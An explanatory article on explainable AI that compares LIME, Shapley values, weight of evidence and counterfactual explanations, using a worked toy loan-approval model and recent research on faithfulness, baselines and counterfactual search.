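# Explaining One Model in Different Ways: Feature Attributions, Counterfactuals and Contrastive Explanations for Different Needs

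## What does it mean to choose an explanation separately from the model?

A machine-learning model, or predictor, is a function that takes a list of features, such as the facts on a loan application, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". Training fits the function to past examples, and many modern models have so many internal parts that nobody can follow how a given input leads to a given output. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such models understandable to people. Many of its methods leave the trained model unchanged and produce a separate explanation of what it does. Somebody then has to choose the kind of explanation, and one that helps a developer find a fault may be useless to a person whose loan application was refused.

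Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a clean repayment history (H), a steady income (I) and a guarantor (G). The model approves applicants who have a clean history and also a steady income, a guarantor or both, which we can write as H and (I or G). Suppose also that all eight combinations of these features are equally common.

| Clean history (H) | Steady income (I) | Guarantor (G) | Output |
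|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse (applicant A) |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse (applicant B) |

Applicant A has a steady income but no clean repayment history or guarantor. Applicant B has none of the three. The model refuses both. A is right next to the model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that lead to different outputs, because a clean repayment history alone would change the refusal to an approval. B is farther away and would need two changes, a clean history plus either a steady income or a guarantor.

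An explanation can cover the whole model (a global explanation) or one prediction (a local one). For this lender, the global explanation is the rule itself, which fits on one line. For a model that classifies whole sentences or images, a complete explanation would be too long to be practical, so people mostly explain one prediction at a time.

### Reading a model and querying it

Some models come with an explanation built in. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and the path an applicant takes through it explains the outcome. The lender could write its rule as a tree that starts with repayment history. A and B both fail at that question, so both receive the same explanation, "no clean history". A different tree could ask about income first, then about a guarantor for people without an income, and about repayment history last. It returns the same output for all eight combinations,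 but B's path is now "no income, no guarantor, refuse", which does not include repayment history. B's refusal therefore has two built-in explanations that share no feature, even though the function is the same.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes a similar criticism of interpretable models in general. A rule list can be explained only with rules, and an additive model (one that sums a separate effect for each feature) only with line graphs. The model's builder also has to decide in advance how detailed the explanation will be, for instance by capping the number of rules.

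The restriction is limited. Even with a fully transparent model such as a tree, someone still has to choose an explanation, because other explanations can be computed from it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) points out that people can read a small tree but get lost in a large one and then need an algorithm to read it for them. The algorithm might, for example, look for a neighbouring end point of the tree with a different output. The paper also cites a study by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training took the feature at the top of a tree for the most important one. With the lender's two trees, that mistake would make repayment history seem the most important feature in one drawing and income in the other.

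The alternative is to ignore the inside of the model. A black box is a system that an observer can study only through its inputs and outputs, either because the owner keeps the workings secret or because they are too complex for anybody to follow. A black-box explainer repeatedly queries the model with altered versions of an application and records the outputs. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, describe a strict version of this setting, in which the explainer has neither the model's parameters nor its training data. Eight queries would reveal the output of the lender's model for every possible application. With thirty yes/no features, this would take more than a billion queries, so practical methods sample inputs close to the one in question and generalise from those.

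The idea predates 2016. Craven and Shavlik (1996) and Baehrens and colleagues (2010) had trained readable models to imitate the predictions of opaque ones, while Strumbelj and Kononenko (2010) and Krause and colleagues (2016) had perturbed inputs and observed how the outputs changed. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same year as their argument, does both. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that the result of any such procedure is an output of the explanation method, not of the model, and that the two may not match.

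### Three true answers for one applicant

Suppose applicant A asks the lender about the refusal. Here are three answers it could give:

- Your repayment history counted against you, and your steady income counted in your favour.
- With a clean repayment history, and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved you.
- The model refuses everybody without a clean repayment history, whatever their income and whether or not they have a guarantor.

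All three answers are true. The one about what counted for and against A is true in a simple statistical sense, because the model approves half of the applicants with a steady income, compared with three in eight overall, and none of those without a clean history. This answer lists evidence for and against approval, meaning features that raise or lower the model's support for it. The list becomes a feature attribution if each feature is given a signed number. The answer about a clean history with everything else unchanged is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The answer about everybody gives a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are.

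Comparing applicants A and B shows why the choice matters. A's sufficient reason would also be true of B, but A's counterfactual would not, because the model would refuse B even with a clean history. B also has no income to count in their favour. If the lender sent everyone a sufficient reason, A and B could receive identical letters, and A's letter wouldn't explain that a clean history was the only thing missing.

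### The 2016 argument

Ribeiro and colleagues discuss explanations in two paragraphs of a short workshop position paper (section 2.2, "Explanation Flexibility"). They argue that once the explanation is separate from the model, one can fit the explanation to the information need, meaning the question a person wants answered, without changing the model. Four claims support this thesis, some more secure than others.

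Users need different kinds of explanation. Some care only about positive evidence, such as the part of an image most responsible for a label. Others want negative evidence, and others want counterfactuals, which describe how the model would behave if certain features had different values. The lender's example makes these differences plausible, but the paper reports no survey of users to show whether their questions actually fall into these groups.

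The paper then suggests, in a parenthesis and without an experiment, that negative evidence helps in debugging. This may be right, because a developer who finds the model refusing a good applicant wants to know what pushed the output towards refusal, and a list of the applicant's strengths will not show that. But it remains a guess until somebody compares how well developers debug with and without the negative evidence.

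Audiences also tolerate different kinds and amounts of detail. A user trained in statistics may cope with a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached), while a linear model, which is a weighted sum, is more intuitive to a layperson. In a 2014 paper, Freitas contrasts one user who found 41 rules overwhelming with another who patiently analysed 29,050. These cases show that tolerance for detail varies widely, but they don't help predict how much a particular user will accept.

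According to the 2016 paper, a developer who can measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, can deliberately trade it off against simplicity. A system could even generate several types of explanation and perhaps choose the most faithful one automatically. LIME already provides a way to do this. It fits a simple stand-in for the model around one input, scores how badly the stand-in misses the model's real outputs nearby, and can compare whole families of stand-ins, such as linear models and decision trees, on that score. *Why Should I Choose You?* (2022) extends the idea with AutoXAI, a tool that ranks explanation methods and their settings on several measures, according to the user's preferences. It leaves the final choice to the user, partly because an explanation with very few features can hide a bias in the model, a concern the 2016 paper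 does not raise.

Measuring faithfulness is feasible once one has chosen a definition. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, provide estimators for black-box explanations and work out how fast the estimators converge. Choosing the definition is harder. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three standard measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One of these measures, sufficiency, keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the model's support for its output remains. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those features and checks whether the support drops sharply.

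A version of both tests is easy to run on the lender's model, with "no clean history" as the reason for B's refusal. Holding that fact fixed and varying everything else leaves the refusal in place, so the reason looks perfectly faithful. Changing only B's history to a clean one also leaves the refusal in place, so by this test the reason accounts for nothing. For A, the same reason passes both tests. Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to a gap in the requirement that an explanation be accurate. "No clean history" could mean that this fact is enough for a refusal or that the refusal depends on it, and only what someone uses the explanation for can settle which.

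Automatic picking has another problem, which would remain even if everybody agreed on one measure. All three answers to applicant A are completely faithful but answer different questions, so a system cannot use a faithfulness score to choose between them. If needs differ, a system can pick by faithfulness only among explanations that answer the same question. LIME does roughly this when it compares one family of stand-ins with another.

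The paper also acknowledges other limits. Local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, since a flexible model can use the same feature in different ways depending on the rest of the input. The form of an explanation can also leave out what matters most. In the paper's example, a neural network judged the sentence "This is not bad" to be positive, and LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together were responsible. A list of separate weights can't show that features matter only in combination, as many do in the lender's rule, with its "and" and its "or".

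They also conceded that some domains require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable there. Consumer credit comes close to this. Shanklin and colleagues report that US law requires a lender who refuses credit to state the principal reasons, and that under the official interpretation these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Some critics go further and deny that any separate explanation can be fully faithful.

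### Question, explanation type and display format

Choosing an explanation involves three choices that people often treat as one. The first is the question. Applicant A, for example, might ask what would have to be different. The second is the explanation type, the kind of content that answers the question, which here is a counterfactual. The third is the display format. The lender could present the same counterfactual in a sentence, or in a table with the repayment history highlighted.

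Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question and map types of question to types of explanation. "Why this prediction?" leads to feature attributions, among other things, and "How could this case get a different prediction?" leads to counterfactuals. The mapping is not one-to-one, since counterfactual examples can also answer "why" and "why not". They deliberately ignored whether the answer is presented as text or as a picture. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, treat presentation as a separate stage, "how to explain", which follows "what to explain". Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, add a step before these two, deciding who the explanation is for.

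*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with varying content and format together. In its experiment, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students read explanations of a cancer-risk calculator's predictions. All the explanations were feature attributions, produced by either SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, or the simpler Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time. Everyone saw SHAP as a bar chart. Half saw Occlusion-1 as a bar chart too, and the other half saw it as a list of sentences.

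When charts and sentences were pooled, both groups of readers felt they understood the Occlusion-1 explanations better than the SHAP ones. Among the public, this seems to reflect the sentences more than the simpler attribution method. Members of the public rated their understanding of the Occlusion-1 sentences at 6.55 out of 10, but their ratings for the two methods' charts were almost the same, at 5.62 for SHAP and 5.49 for Occlusion-1. Medical students rated the sentences no higher than the charts (6.73 against 6.81), so the benefit of text may depend on the reader. Text may also mostly affect how well readers feel they understand, since the researchers found no evidence that participants were better at picking the correct description of what the numbers meant with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP.

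*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) similarly found that adding text from a language model to existing charts raised self-rated understanding for all seven kinds of chart it tested, from image heatmaps to SHAP plots. So if an experiment gives one group a counterfactual in a sentence and another group an attribution in a bar chart, researchers cannot tell whether the type of explanation or its format made the difference.

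## What counts as evidence for and against a prediction?

A feature attribution assigns a number to each item on the list of what counted for and against applicant A. The number measures how far a feature raised or lowered the output relative to a starting point. LIME, Shapley values and weight of evidence use different starting points, and their numbers mean different things even where the signs agree.

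### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. It starts by splitting the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text, patches of similar pixels in an image or the facts in an application. It then works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by switching random parts off, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches.
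2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the attribution.

The fitted model g is the one that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model under explanation. L measures unfaithfulness. It adds up the squared gaps between f and g over all the copies, each multiplied by the copy's weight π. That weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls off. A small σ makes the explanation very local, and a large one makes it closer to a summary of the whole model. Ω measures complexity and controls how much the reader has to take in. In the 2016 experiments it was a hard limit of K features. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them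 with Lasso, a form of regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients of those it kept.

The lender's model is small enough for LIME to use all eight applications instead of a random sample. Suppose that each difference from applicant A divides an application's weight by nine. The coefficients for approval are then −0.91 for "no clean history", +0.09 for "steady income" and −0.01 for "no guarantor". If all eight applications have equal weight, the coefficients become −0.75, +0.25 and −0.25. The missing guarantor matters as much as the income under equal weighting but has almost no effect under the first weighting, because a guarantor makes a difference only to applicants with a clean history and no steady income, who differ from A in two ways and so get little weight.

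Both sets of numbers are correct for their neighbourhood, and it's hard to say which neighbourhood is right. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a very irregular decision surface calls for a small kernel width, but that people rarely know the surface's shape in advance. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, and that the random copies make the explanation vary from run to run.

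There is some evidence that LIME finds the right features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average, but the test didn't check whether it gave them weights of the right sign and size. The paper also describes cases that LIME can't handle. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone is everywhere in the image.

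LIME's stand-in can also be wrong about the input it explains. For applicant B, with equal weights, the fitted sum gives an approval score of −0.25, but the model's output is 0. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found such mismatches systematically in their benchmarks. Their own method considers only weighted sums that exactly reproduce the model's output at the input being explained.

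### Shapley values: sharing out the difference

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost or gain among the players. When they are used to explain a model, the features are the players, and they share the difference between the model's output for one input and a starting value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea. Their starting value is the model's expected output when none of the features are known.

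Suppose we learn the facts about applicant A one at a time and keep track of the expected approval. Before we know anything it is 0.375, since the model approves three of the eight combinations. Learning that A has a steady income raises it to 0.5. Learning that A has no clean history takes it to 0, whatever else we know. The size of each step depends on the order in which we learn the facts, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average step over all possible orders. As a formula, with n features:

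φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S and average over the others. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Applicant A has six orders:

| Order of learning | No clean history (H) | Steady income (I) | No guarantor (G) |
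|---|---|---|---|
| H, I, G | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| H, G, I | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| I, H, G | −0.500 | +0.125 | 0 |
| I, G, H | −0.500 | +0.125 | 0 |
| G, H, I | −0.250 | 0 | −0.125 |
| G, I, H | −0.500 | +0.250 | −0.125 |
| **Average** | **−0.417** | **+0.083** | **−0.042** |

The averages add up to −0.375, the difference between A's output of 0 and the starting value of 0.375. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, for a given way of representing missing features, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with local accuracy and two other properties. One of these two, consistency, means that a feature's number can't fall when the model changes to depend on it more.

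They also found that if LIME drops its complexity penalty and weights the copies in a particular way, its regression returns Shapley values. That weighting favours copies with nearly all or nearly none of their parts switched on, whereas LIME's own weighting favours copies close to the original. The regression version, Kernel SHAP, is useful because the exact calculation needs every subset of features, which soon becomes impractical.

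### What a one-sided display leaves out

A's question is about the refusal, so we reverse the signs. The lack of a clean history is strong evidence for refusal (0.417), the lack of a guarantor is weak evidence for it (0.042), and the steady income is evidence against it (0.083).

If the lender showed only the evidence for refusal, A would see two items that add up to 0.458, which is more than the 0.375 they are supposed to explain, and would have no way to find out why. For applicant B, the same calculation gives 0.208 for the repayment history and 0.083 each for the missing income and the missing guarantor, all of it evidence for refusal. A and B would then receive similar lists, both headed by repayment history, and the only sign of the one fact in A's favour would be that A's list has one item fewer than B's.

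Koriche and colleagues give an example with larger opposing effects, in which a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. A short credit history adds 11 percentage points to the rate, and a low debt ratio lowers it by 3. An applicant who sees only the 11-point increase can't reconstruct the rate and doesn't learn that the low debt ratio is worth keeping.

Explanations of image classifications often show only the evidence for a label. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph of an acoustic guitar for which a neural network's top guess was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. They showed only the patches that supported each label, and the fretboard explained the mistake well. But a developer can't tell from the picture whether any other part of the guitar counted against "electric" and was outweighed.

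### Weight of evidence

Weight of evidence goes back to Peirce in 1878, and Good developed it from 1950 onwards. It compares how common a feature is when a hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. For a feature x and a hypothesis h, the weight is

log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight of evidence favours the hypothesis h, and a negative one counts against it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a method for explaining classifiers. The method is attractive mainly because, by Bayes' rule, adding the weights to the prior log odds of h gives its log odds after the evidence.

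Suppose one borrower in five defaults, so the prior odds of default are 1 to 4. One fact about a borrower is three times as common among defaulters as among other borrowers, a likelihood ratio of 3. Another is half as common among defaulters as among other borrowers, a ratio of 0.5. If the two facts are independent within each group, we can multiply the prior odds by both ratios to get 1/4 × 3 × 0.5 = 3/8, which is a probability of 0.27. In natural logarithms, we add the prior log odds of −1.39 to the two facts' weights, +1.10 and −0.69, for a total of −0.98.

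On balance, the evidence therefore favours default by +0.41 and raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.27. Default is still unlikely because it was unlikely to begin with, but someone who sees only the two weights could easily conclude that the model predicts default. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues display the prior separately because people are known to neglect base rates. Displaying it may not be enough, because seven of the ten machine-learning practitioners they interviewed struggled to understand and use prior probabilities during the tutorial.

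LIME and SHAP track how the output changes when features change, while weight of evidence measures how typical a feature is of each class. The two approaches coincide for some simple models, such as logistic regression, but not in general. To use weight of evidence on a black box, one must first fit a second model to the black box's predictions to estimate how common each feature is in each class.

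Assuming that the facts are independent can give the combined weight the wrong sign. Taken alone, A's steady income has a weight of +0.51 for approval, because two thirds of approved applicants have one, compared with two fifths of refused applicants. The missing guarantor alone has a weight of −0.59. The model approves half of the applicants with a steady income and no guarantor, compared with three in eight overall, so the correct weight for the pair is +0.51. Adding the separate weights instead gives a slightly negative total, which wrongly suggests that the two facts together make approval less likely.

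Computing each weight given the features already counted fixes this error. If income comes first, its weight is +0.51 and the guarantor's is 0. If the guarantor comes first, its weight is −0.59 and income's is +1.10. Both orders give the right total, but they split it differently. The 2021 method uses a single order, whereas Shapley values average over all orders. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues found that they could estimate the weights well from limited samples, but they tested this on a classifier that satisfied the independence assumption by construction, so the result is little help in judging errors like the one above.

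In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe a decision-making experiment that gave people weighted evidence for and against each of three price bands for a house. They also propose letting an expert reduce a weight. For example, a clinician looking at a skin image might set the weight for dense hair to zero, because the feature affects the model's output but has no medical relevance.

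*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) does the same for seven skin diagnoses, using visual features such as regular pigmentation. The tool changes the original classifier by replacing its last layer with a weight-of-evidence model. Performance changed only slightly. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 80.3 to 80.6 for one network and fell from 77.1 to 75.8 for another.

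### Two meanings of "negative evidence"

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in their position paper that some users want negative evidence, but they didn't define the term. It can mean a feature of the input that counts against the outcome, as A's steady income counts against refusal. It can also mean something missing from the input that would have changed the outcome if present, as a clean history would have for A. Some contrastive methods search for these missing features, known as pertinent negatives.

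Evidence against a prediction is easy to confuse with an absent feature that would have changed the prediction, because a feature in the input can record that something is absent. In an example from the LIME paper, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. Sneezing and a headache support the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it. This doesn't mean that fatigue would have changed the prediction, since a tired patient would presumably have looked even more like a flu case.

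Applicant A's lack of a guarantor has a Shapley value of −0.042, so it counts against approval, but the model would still refuse A even if A had one.

Whether an attribution can include an absence depends on how the data is coded. LIME explains a text by deleting words from it and never adds any, so a missing word can't receive a coefficient. Lundberg and Lee formally require that a part absent from the simplified input get zero. In a table, an absence can receive an attribution because "guarantor: no" is a value like any other. The coding can also count one fact twice. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a table with separate columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker". An explanation may then credit a non-smoker's low cancer risk both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker.

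Readers can also confuse a negative weight with a negative value of the feature itself. Some of the practitioners Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed did this, and two gave wrong answers as a result. A sentence such as "your income counted in your favour" avoids this problem and can't be mistaken for "with an income, you would have been approved".

### Compared with what?

The Shapley values for applicant A used the average of all eight combinations as the starting point, or baseline. A lender could instead compare A with one particular applicant, by giving every "missing" feature that person's value. The model, A's application and the formula all stay the same, but the results change:

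| A compared with | Baseline output | No clean history | Steady income | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average of all eight | 0.375 | −0.417 | +0.083 | −0.042 |
| an approved applicant with all three | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| an approved applicant with a clean history and a guarantor but no income | 1 | −0.833 | +0.167 | −0.333 |
| applicant B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's income has an attribution of zero when A is compared with somebody who also has an income. A's missing guarantor counts eight times as much in the comparison with the applicant who has a guarantor but no income as it did in the comparison with the average. Every feature has an attribution of zero when A is compared with B, because B also lacks a clean history and no mixture of the two applications gets approved. Each row correctly answers a different question, and readers can't tell which question a bar chart answers unless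 it states the baseline.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts from physical data. A variable may look important simply because its value is far from the chosen baseline. An arbitrary baseline can also make attributions depend on how a feature is coded. If a model adds up weighted features and the baseline is all zeros, gender contributes only for people coded 1, so swapping the codes changes who gets a contribution. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (2022) shows that, for a model of this kind, the coding makes no difference with an average baseline.

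Averaging creates another problem when features are related. Filling in the missing features from the whole population can create applicants who couldn't exist. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that filling them in only from people who share the known features can credit features the model never uses, because one feature can reveal the value of another. They trained a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and all seven still received non-zero attributions, whereas a single fixed baseline would have given them zero. In a fairness audit, this could make a model seem to use a protected characteristic when it doesn't.

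Standard quality checks may not reveal the effect of the baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compares two baselines for one sample from a simulated flow and finds large differences between the attributions, yet the faithfulness scores in its tests hardly depend on the baseline. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which approximates Shapley values for small molecules, compares its estimates with the exact values for each of three baselines. It reports that its values are robust to the choice of baseline, but the comparison shows only that the approximation works for all three, not whether the values are similar across baselines.

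The people who read the explanations do notice a difference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of a missing feature, using the same screen layout throughout, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Reviewers found explanations clearest when the method drew each missing feature independently from the data, as the average baseline does for A, and least clear when it set missing features to zero. None of the definitions reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but several made reviewers more confident than they were without any explanation.

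Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, and cite a proof that no method can have every property one might reasonably want. They propose a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report along with the numbers. That seems right for researchers, but a refused applicant is unlikely to read a checklist, and a few words such as "compared with the average applicant" would help them more.

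### Same model, same applicant, different run

Even with a fixed method, feature attributions can change from one run to the next. SHAP usually fills in missing features from a random sample of the data, called the background, and a new sample gives a slightly different baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused loan. In one run, the top features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, with the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

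How often this happens depends on the data. With 100 background rows and one type of neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs on a large credit dataset. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature kept its place about 96% of the time. The researchers suggest that rankings change easily when several features have similar values, which also explains why a measure of overall numerical difference showed almost no instability. They didn't control every source of randomness inside SHAP, so the background sample may not account for all the variation.

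Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data made the runs agree much more often, but it also changed the baseline, so the SHAP values measured something slightly different. On the large credit dataset, the top-three lists computed with the summary differed from those computed with the full data by more than the researchers' threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Averaging several runs and showing how much they vary seems safer, although it takes more computing time.

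Data preparation can also change a feature's attribution. In a 2025 paper, Hwang and colleagues kept the model and SHAP fixed but grouped people's ages into twelve bands. For one person in an income dataset, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and its SHAP value dropped from 0.99 to 0.37. Grouping ages is common practice, so a company could use it to hide its model's reliance on age, and an auditor might see nothing suspicious.

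### Interactions and changes

A model approves an applicant with a clean history, a steady income and a guarantor, and the Shapley values for these features are +0.458, +0.083 and +0.083. The model would still approve the applicant without either the income or the guarantor, but would refuse if both were missing. The Shapley values don't show that the two are substitutes, because a different model in which each added a little on its own could produce the same three numbers.

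One can compute a separate number for each pair of features, but thirty features have 435 pairs, and the values for pairs are harder to estimate accurately than those for single features. With its default baseline, *TN-SHAP-G* produced estimates whose similarity to the exact values was 0.997 out of 1 for single features and 0.868 for pairs.

An attribution also doesn't show what would happen if somebody acted on it. Sarpong and Commey distinguish it from a causal effect, which is the result of changing a feature in the real world, where other features may change with it. The problem arises for the lender's model even if no other feature changes. A clean repayment history is the largest item on B's list, but the model would still reject B if B obtained one.

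## How do counterfactual and contrastive explanations answer "why not"?

A counterfactual explanation can show applicant B how to get an approval, which Shapley values can't do. Ideally, it describes the nearest input that gets a different output.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate the idea with an applicant who earns £30,000, doesn't get a loan, and would have got it with £45,000. To find the nearest such input, they look for the x′ that solves

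min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real input, f is the model and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term penalises x′ for missing the wanted output, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ controls how much a miss matters. Training a model involves a similar calculation, but training adjusts the model's weights to fit the data, while this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. In practice the program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again, until the output is close enough to y′.

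In the loan example, suppose that the model's score is income divided by £60,000, that the lender approves at 0.75, and that £10,000 of income counts as one unit of distance. While λ is 12 or less, the best x′ is the applicant's own income, because moving away from it adds more to the loss through distance than it removes by bringing the score closer to 0.75. Above 12, the best income is £45,000 − £180,000/λ, which is £36,000 for λ = 20, £43,200 for λ = 100 and £44,820 for λ = 1,000. As λ grows, the best income approaches £45,000 from below but never reaches it. An applicant who was told £44,820 and reached it would still be refused, so someone has to check the final answer against the model.

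### Searching with queries alone

Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with ADAM, a standard training algorithm that follows gradients. Here, the gradients measure how the model's output responds to tiny changes in each input, and anyone who has the neural network itself can compute them exactly. The model is therefore the "black box" of the paper's title only to the applicant, since the person running the search can see inside it.

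For an outsider who can only submit applications, the simplest option with yes/no features is to try each change on its own, then every pair of changes, and so on. For applicant A this takes at most three queries. For B, all three single changes fail, and then two of the three pairs succeed. With thirty features, submitting all billion possible applications would be impractical, but trying every combination of up to three changes takes a manageable 4,525 queries. A query-only search is therefore practical as long as the answer changes only a few features.

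Numerical features have too many values to try them all. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (Rathi, 2019) therefore borrows values from real examples. The method first finds the features whose Shapley values count against the wanted output. It then takes the 50 training examples nearest to the input, copies the values of those features from each example into the input, and runs the model on each result. If none gets the wanted output, it widens the search to 100 neighbours, then 150. For one iris flower with petals 1.4 cm long, the method found seven variants that the model would assign to a different species, all with petals between 3.0 and 4.0 cm long.

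Rathi's method returns every hit, including changes that are larger than necessary. For applicant A, both the repayment history and the missing guarantor have negative Shapley values, so the program would replace both with each neighbour's values. Some of its answers would give A a guarantor as well as a clean history, although the clean history alone is enough.

Another option is to estimate the gradients by changing the features slightly and querying the model again. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) mentions a method that does this for black-box models. The model must return a score, because an output of only "approve" or "refuse" stays the same under most small changes.

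### Criteria that conflict

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the desired output for it. Researchers usually also want it to be close to the original input, change few features, be plausible (an input that could occur in reality) and be actionable (a change that the person could make). These aims often conflict, and closeness can be defined in more than one way.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law school admission test (LSAT). They asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be exactly average. One student with a below-average prediction had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Three distance measures gave three answers:

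| Distance measure | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| *The student's real values* | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Sum of squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Sum of squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Sum of absolute changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first measure produced a GPA of 8.4, which nobody has, because GPAs span a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so even an absurd jump in GPA adds little to the distance. Scaling the changes fixes this. Wachter and colleagues recommend the last measure, which divides each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median). Counterfactuals found with this measure also tend to change fewer features. With squared changes, moving one feature by two units adds 4 to the distance, while moving two features by one unit each adds only 2, so the search spreads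 the change across features. With absolute changes, both add 2, and the search can put the whole change into whichever feature affects the output most.

Race caused a different problem because the search treated it as an ordinary number. The data coded white as 0 and Black as 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The researchers then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. For both Black students in their table, the nearest counterfactual included being white. One of them would have received an average prediction if they had been white and scored 33.5 on the LSAT.

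This is useless as advice to a student, but it's good evidence that the model depends on race. Allowing only actionable changes would have hidden that evidence from the student and any auditor. A lender could reasonably run two searches, one restricted to what applicants can change and an unrestricted one for people checking the model.

Making a counterfactual plausible can also require changing more features. A counterfactual that raises only an applicant's income leaves their occupation unchanged, even if nobody in that occupation earns that much. Wachter and colleagues suggest that one could calculate changes in income and career together, which is more realistic but makes the explanation longer. They ignored such dependencies in their experiments. They argue that an accurate causal model is hard to build and that people checking their records for errors don't need one. This argument is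 convincing for a mistyped income but less so for advice, since a person who changes one fact about their life often changes others.

A distance based on the spread of the data doesn't measure effort either. Finding a guarantor might take one applicant a phone call and be impossible for another. In the pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), users often disagreed with the fixed feature weights, so the paper proposes weights based on how hard each user thinks each change would be.

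### Several answers, or a range

Applicant B has two equally good counterfactuals, since a clean history can be combined with either a steady income or a guarantor. A program that stops at the first counterfactual it finds would give B one of them arbitrarily, so B might hear about a steady income when a relative would be willing to act as guarantor. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) consider this kind of irrelevance the more pressing concern about methods that return a single alternative input.

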